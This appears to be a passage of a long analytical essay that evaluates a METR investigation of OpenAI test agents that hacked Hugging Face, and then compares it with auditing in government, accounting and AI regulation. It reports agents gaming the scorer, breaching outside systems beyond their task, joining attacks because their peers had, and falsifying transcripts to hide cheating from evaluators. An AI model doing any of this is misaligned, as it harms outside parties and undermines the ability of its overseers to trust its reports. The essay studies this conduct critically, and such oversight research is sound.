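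The evidence strongly supports the claim that the agents wanted information about the scorer. It moderately supports the claim that this was their primary motive, so "seemed" is the right word there. The investigators also found that agents often joined the attack hoping to find something useful, with no clear idea how it would help them, so many may not have had a definite primary motive.

### What OpenAI's report says

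Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page analysis on the same day. In the analysis, OpenAI repeats the earlier account that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", but gives no evidence that finding the solutions mattered more to them than learning about the scorer.

In the same section, OpenAI describes models tampering with their records to hide from the evaluator that they had obtained the flag by cheating. Those models already had the flag or expected to get it. OpenAI's sentence about solutions is probably true of many agents, but it omits what seems to have been the more common reason for the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not respond to it.

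The two reports also appear inconsistent about the tampering. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. This matters because OpenAI plans to rely more on automated monitoring.

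OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced an earlier alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered an alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which addresses that weakness if they follow the rule.

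### Transcripts that the agents falsified

A transcript records an agent's reasoning, the commands it ran and the outputs it received. Some agents made their transcripts show false commands or outputs. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output in the transcript reads "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear cases of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%.

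The true share is probably higher, because the AI classifier that searched for these cases missed some, including falsification by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators found only small, obvious tests. They argue that if any agents had progressed to falsification that left no trace, others would probably have made attempts of intermediate quality, and the investigators found none. The argument is reasonable because the agents developed their methods in stages and shared them on the board, but a search that missed some crude cases is weak evidence that no subtle ones exist.

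Falsified commands and outputs mainly cast doubt on conclusions about what the agents did. They cast less doubt on the conclusion about motive, because it depends on the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators found no sign that agents had tampered with that reasoning. The effort agents put into falsification also supports the investigators' account, because it shows how much the agents cared about what the scorer would see.

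The investigators used several cross-checks:

- **Messages against transcripts.** They picked 100 messages from the board at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found 93, and identified the likely author of another 6.
- **Estimated times against known times.** Individual actions in the transcripts had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions.
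- **Transcripts against Hugging Face's account.** Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access then.

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the first check that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. This conclusion is slightly too confident, since 99 matches out of 100 are consistent with a true share of about 95%. The check also can't detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

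The board's own records could have been altered too. By the time OpenAI copied them on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that anyone had materially changed the records. However, they had no transcripts from the days just before the copy.

Hugging Face's account is valuable because the company kept records separate from OpenAI's. OpenAI also found that the agents' files contained login details Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. These matches help confirm what happened, but not why it happened.

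### Can an agent's stated reasoning reveal its motive?

The reasoning a model writes before it acts could mislead an investigator if the model deliberately hid its reasons, or if the reasons it wrote had little influence on what it did.

There is fairly good evidence against deliberate hiding. The agents wrote openly about cheating and seemed to assume the scorer would not see their reasoning. A scan for agents planning to manipulate their reasoning found none. Wijk and colleagues also note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' written reasoning, which is the kind of pressure that had worried METR in Anthropic's case.

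A candid explanation can still be wrong. An agent might join an attack mainly because hundreds of others already had, and then write that it hoped to learn about the scorer. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Training may also have influenced the agents. OpenAI found that the research model's tendency to probe systems it was not supposed to touch had increased during one of its training runs, and that it had sometimes been rewarded for doing so. An agent might not mention a habit it acquired this way.

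Experiments could help separate these explanations. OpenAI could rerun the same model under altered conditions, which would be a direct form of the counterfactual test; an air crash investigator can't repeat a flight with the same crew. If agents no longer attacked outside systems when told exactly how the scorer works, that would be strong evidence for the investigators' account. Wijk and colleagues could not run these experiments because they had no access to the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

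In an experiment, OpenAI found that agents taking ExploitGym could become over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when given the instructions and software set-up used in its products. This suggests that the instructions and set-up had a large effect on the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't show what the agents in July were trying to achieve.

### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments that models process) long, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The copies produced well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check.

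Wijk and colleagues describe several mistakes they did not notice for some time. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain. Such random errors make the counts less precise but do not necessarily favour either motive.

Bias is a bigger problem because it can shift every count in the same direction. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

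GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Running more copies of the model would not solve this, because they are likely to share the same blind spots.

The conclusions most at risk are those that depend on the AI analysts finding nothing. For example, the analysts reported that agents only rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans. But their first scan for deception missed the falsified outputs, which the investigators discovered later and then searched for specifically. The scan could therefore have missed other kinds of deception too. OpenAI also reported little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, but it also relied on reviews of the agents' reasoning, so its finding is only partly independent confirmation.

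As precautions, the investigators read selected passages themselves, rewrote their instructions when the results were poor, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. When a classifier could not reliably distinguish messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer, they merged the two categories. They also argue, surely correctly, that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

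A small human check would still have strengthened the conclusion about motive. Suppose the investigators had picked 20 of the 60 or so "scorer" labels at random, read the surrounding reasoning, and agreed with all 20. By the rule of three, the error rate would probably be below 15%, well short of the 25% needed to produce a tie. The passages are hard to understand out of context, so reading them would have taken time, but much less than reading whole transcripts.

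### Six days and seven questions

Critics objected that three investigators with six days on site could not adequately investigate an incident this large. OpenAI had originally planned only two days, but invited the investigators back twice after they questioned whether their data was complete.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | They could not tell how complete the data were. |
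| 5–6 August | About 285 | They could trace only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack to an author. |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They had nearly all the relevant transcripts, and agents had falsified some of them. |

If the investigation had ended after two days, its readers would not have known that agents had successfully falsified transcripts. Each return visit substantially changed the investigators' understanding, so a fourth might have found something new. They also ran out of time to read much of the analysis from some scans, including one for agents evading security systems.

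Critics also thought the scope was too narrow. The investigators could answer only seven questions agreed with OpenAI, about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, its response and the later attack on its own systems were also out of scope.

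The investigators had already addressed some of these concerns in their report. They described OpenAI as forthcoming, said the wider data it shared had greatly strengthened their work, and argued that the arrangement set a strong precedent. They also admitted worrying that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. This worry affected some of their decisions while they drafted the report and negotiated what OpenAI could redact, but they stood by their substantive claims. This disclosure is useful, though readers can't tell which passages the worry changed.

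The limited scope doesn't weaken the answers to the seven questions, but nobody can cite the investigation as evidence on the questions it left out. OpenAI called the incident "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The report by Wijk and colleagues can't support that description, because they did not look for similar incidents.

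OpenAI's own evidence partly contradicts it. None of the three ingredients was rare. More than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An attack as large as the one on Hugging Face may well have been unusual, but the behaviour that led to it had been going on for weeks.

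## Who does the checking and what they are allowed to see

The three investigators at OpenAI had to ask for more data as they went along, and OpenAI could have refused. In older fields, a law or a standing procedure often settles in advance who checks a report and what that person may read.

### Tracing a draft back to its file

GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which reviewed the Navy's case about the USS Iowa, also checks its own reports before publishing them, using a procedure it calls referencing. The team that wrote a draft marks each statement with the document that supports it. An experienced auditor who did not work on the project then uses the marks to check that the facts, figures and dates match the documents, that the evidence supports the findings, and that the conclusions and recommendations follow logically. The team must address the auditor's queries before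 GAO publishes the report.

Suppose a draft states that inspectors visited 40 dams and found cracks in 12, and that the responsible agency was therefore neglecting its dams. The referencer can check both numbers against the inspection log in minutes. Checking the "therefore" takes longer, because she has to ask whether cracks in 12 of 40 dams are unusual and whether the agency knew about them. Johnson had to reconstruct this kind of reasoning from the published dredger report, but a referencer can ask the authors what they meant.

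An internal reviewer is less independent than an outsider because she works for the same organisation as the audit team. She also sees mainly the evidence that the team collected. If the team never asked for the audited agency's repair records, checking the statements in the draft will not lead her to them.

Other government auditors in the US follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*. The current edition (2024) applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. The standards have suggested referencing as one way to keep a report accurate, but have not required it.

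### Inspecting the auditors

A company's auditor gives an opinion on whether its financial statements are fair and, for many listed companies, on whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that give these opinions. It inspects the six largest firms every year.

PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors choose some of the firm's audits and review part of each, usually the areas that are most complex or most likely to contain a serious misstatement. They check whether the firm had obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion when it signed. If the evidence fell well short, they list the audit in Part I.A of their report, under the heading "Audits with Unsupported Opinions".

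One of the Deloitte audits on that list concerned a consumer goods company. Deloitte had not identified and tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices the company used to record revenue in certain business units. In one unit, it had also tested too small a sample of the revenue itself.

The company's revenue figure may still have been right. The PCAOB warns that a Part I.A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the financial statements are materially misstated. Its inspectors often can't tell, because they have only the records the auditor kept and the company's public disclosures, with no direct access to the company's managers or books. They put audit opinions that proved incorrect in a separate category, such as when a company restates its accounts because of the inspection. Deloitte had no opinions in that category in 2025.

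*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest deficiency rates, which the PCAOB published on 13 August 2026. The table gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
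| **These four together** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Audits outside this group often do worse. The PCAOB found problems in 39% of all audits it inspected in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). For audits of brokerage firms, the 2025 figure was 66%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

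These percentages don't estimate the share of all audits that are deficient, because the inspectors mostly pick audits they consider risky. Of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed in 2025, they chose 48 for risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies emerging topics chose the other 4. All three deficient audits came from the group chosen for risk, as did all nine in 2024. So the inspectors found no Part I.A deficiency in the 24 audits they chose at random over the two years. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a deficiency rate as high as about 12%, and the true rate could be higher because the inspectors read only part of each audit.

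### Did the Big Four really improve?

*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, asks whether the rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year because the firms improved or because the regulator became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the regulator's budget.

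The post's author first tries to rule out luck. EY went from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to 3 out of 64, and he puts the chance that random variation accounts for this at 1 in 6,000, or 1 in 14,000 for the four firms together. An AI model made both calculations and he checked them. These figures are the probability of so large a fall if nothing had changed, not the probability that luck explains the fall. The calculations also assume that the two years' inspections were alike, but the PCAOB cautions that its mix of audits and topics varies, so results are not necessarily comparable over time or between firms. At Deloitte, for instance, the inspectors reviewed inventory in 12 audits in 2024 and 22 in 2025.

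Luck is still a poor explanation for a fall this big, which leaves better audits, a different selection of audits, or gentler inspectors. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The author doubts that all four firms improved so much at once, and notes that the PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but nothing comparable this time. He also points out that all four reports had the same date a year earlier, while this time Deloitte's and KPMG's are dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. The different dates could mean that some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings.

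He admits that this rests one speculation on another. The dates may indicate a dispute over some findings, but they don't show who won or who was right. BDO's rate also fell steeply, which fits general improvement or leniency better than it fits favours for the four most influential firms.

Each firm sees a draft of its inspection report and has 30 days to challenge it, so comparing the drafts with the published versions would settle whether findings had disappeared. The law keeps the drafts confidential, but a firm may discuss them with its clients' audit committees. The author suggests that those committees ask about the drafts, and that Congress could too.

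### Thirty-two companies, checked twice

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, has similarly checked a regulator of AI. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates or assess staff for promotion must have each tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify the people affected. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares the rates. The law sets no ratio that a tool must reach, so an employer can comply whatever the audit finds.

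The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

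The department and the Comptroller reviewed the same companies' published audits, so their counts probably differ because they read the audits differently. The Comptroller found that the department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. His count is also uncertain, because it covers potential violations that nobody had ruled on, and one company could account for several. But even if half of them turned out not to be violations, eight or nine would remain, compared with the one the department found.

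The department relied on complaints to find other offenders. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints would therefore have been weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

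Someone reviewing published audits can't learn much about employers that publish none. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study that found audit reports from only 14 of 267 employers. Most of the 14 showed no bias by a federal rule of thumb, although other research suggested that many hiring tools fail it. The researchers inferred that employers were withholding unfavourable audits, perhaps on the advice of lawyers who thought breaking the law was less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination claim.

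That is plausible, but an employer may also publish nothing simply because it has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, for example because the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that has decided its tool is exempt from one that is hiding a bad result.

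### The terms for outsiders at AI companies

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), AI developers usually give reviewers access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public seldom sees. METR is unusual in publishing its terms, which differed considerably across three pieces of work in 2026: METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

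| Work | Non-public evidence | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's argument on automated research | The survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review and some monitoring results | Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. |
| Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's most capable internal models with their raw reasoning, and information on how the company used and monitored AI | A company could redact or anonymise its own information, or drop out unannounced. It had no right to approve the report. |
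| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and answers from OpenAI's staff | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. |

Anthropic did not use its veto over publication and made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, which made the veto less dangerous because people would probably have noticed if no review had appeared. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's control to redactions.

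The Frontier Risk Report gave companies no veto, but its terms could have left a gap in the data. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and any company could leave before approving the use of its information. If a fifth company had taken part, disliked its private report and left, readers would never have known, and the public report would have covered only the companies willing to stay. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

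METR also discloses that it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary care, but a reviewer who depends on a company's goodwill may demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, and readers can't check for this without seeing what was omitted.

Redaction had a more visible effect on the investigation at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues' private report contained over 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Their conclusion about the agents' motive depends on this reasoning, and readers can't check a paraphrase against the original. The investigators say at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.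 This helps, but readers have to trust their judgement of what was important. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation. This is its standard policy, though it does accept free computing credit. HireVue, in contrast, hired the consultancy that audited it, and listed companies pay their own auditors. A reviewer who takes no fee has less reason to please the company, but may still need its permission to do another review.

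A developer can also go without an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz noted in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

Readers of most AI test reports can't make comparisons like these. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully each described the circumstances of the testing, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (a comprehensive account). The average was 1.25 for what the testers examined, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer had chosen and paid them. Only three reports scored above 0 on the last point. The scores measure disclosure, so a low one doesn't show that anyone had a conflict of interest.

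### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose replacing these private arrangements with regular audits of leading AI developers. The auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much the auditors could have missed. The costs and dates below are the authors' rough estimates from January 2026.

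| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months. They query the model from outside and see a few internal documents. | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months. They get partial access to the model's workings, safety documents, logs and staff. | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
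| 3. High | Years. They get full access to the models and may examine anything. | Extremely sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident records and make unannounced inspections. | Entirely new ways of evading them | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

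The authors recommend that developers of advanced AI start with level 1, and that the leading companies soon move up to level 2. Level 4 is for very high-stakes cases, such as verifying an agreement between the US and China.

They also suggest how auditors should word their conclusions. At level 1, auditors might write that in a three-week evaluation, using outside access, they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This wording describes the search along with its result, so readers can judge how much to rely on a clean result. They also propose that each conclusion state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This rule would have helped with DeepMind's safety case, which covered later models for only about four months.

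The levels mainly measure how well auditors can verify the evidence. Checking the reasoning needs less access. DeepMind's outside reviewers could find the undefined term "severe harm" by reading the safety case. But METR learned that Anthropic was wrong about the pressure on its model's reasoning only because METR could question the company. At level 2, auditors would verify most or all of a developer's safety case, which should include its logic. Still, an auditor with full access can accept a bad argument, and a high level would not reveal that.

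Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits. They do recognise that the auditors would need checking, and recommend a body like the PCAOB to accredit auditors and hold them to account.

### Compliance with a policy, or the reasoning behind it

An auditor can test whether a developer followed its own safety policy, or whether its conclusion about risk is justified. Suppose the policy requires the developer to survey its staff before ruling out a dangerous ability. An auditor checking compliance would confirm that the survey took place, while one checking the reasoning would ask whether answers of "below 50%" can support a claim of very low risk. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff would pass the compliance check but fail the check on reasoning.

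Compliance is also hard to test if the policy is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". An auditor can rarely find that a company broke such a promise. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which leaves auditors without an acceptance criterion.

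The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which one of the study's authors helped design. But the researchers also calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. So companies could be much more specific by doing what some of their peers already do.

Legislators have started to rely on these policies. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. As passed, the law did not require an outside audit. It holds each developer to its own policy, so a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

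The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to testing the reasoning. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets specified criteria, so they can't set the standard entirely by themselves. For each model the code covers, they must also explain why they consider the risks acceptable, which gives the office an argument it can examine. They must usually have independent evaluators test the model too, but the code doesn't ask those evaluators to judge that explanation.

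### The case against compulsory audits

A law requiring AI developers to undergo audits would have drawbacks. A $1 million audit is a small expense for the largest companies but a serious one for a smaller competitor. Each auditor with deep access to a model is also another person from whom someone could steal it.

A more serious objection is that there may be too few good auditors. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and that the number of auditors might grow at the expense of quality. If a law requires audits before enough people can do them, companies can hire whoever asks the fewest questions. In January 2026 only level 1 audits were feasible, and these can't detect deliberate concealment. The public might trust an official audit more than it deserves. Legislators could also write today's tests into law just as new models make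 them obsolete.

Legally requiring companies to share data could also make them less open. OpenAI chose to give its investigators far more data than it first gave them, but a company under a legal duty might hand over only what the law requires.

New York City's hiring law made audits compulsory, but few employers published one, which gives some support to the sceptics. However, the law's record is better evidence against weak enforcement than against compulsory audits, because employers could decide whether the law applied to them and the department responsible missed most of the potential violations that the Comptroller found.

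The objection about candour is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to voluntary access too. Companies could leave METR's pilot without announcing it, and Anthropic could have vetoed a review. A law could remove those powers by guaranteeing auditors access and the right to publish, while still letting auditors choose the tests. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on incentives, such as requiring audits of AI systems that governments buy. That would cover fewer developers but give auditors time to improve before every developer had to hire them.
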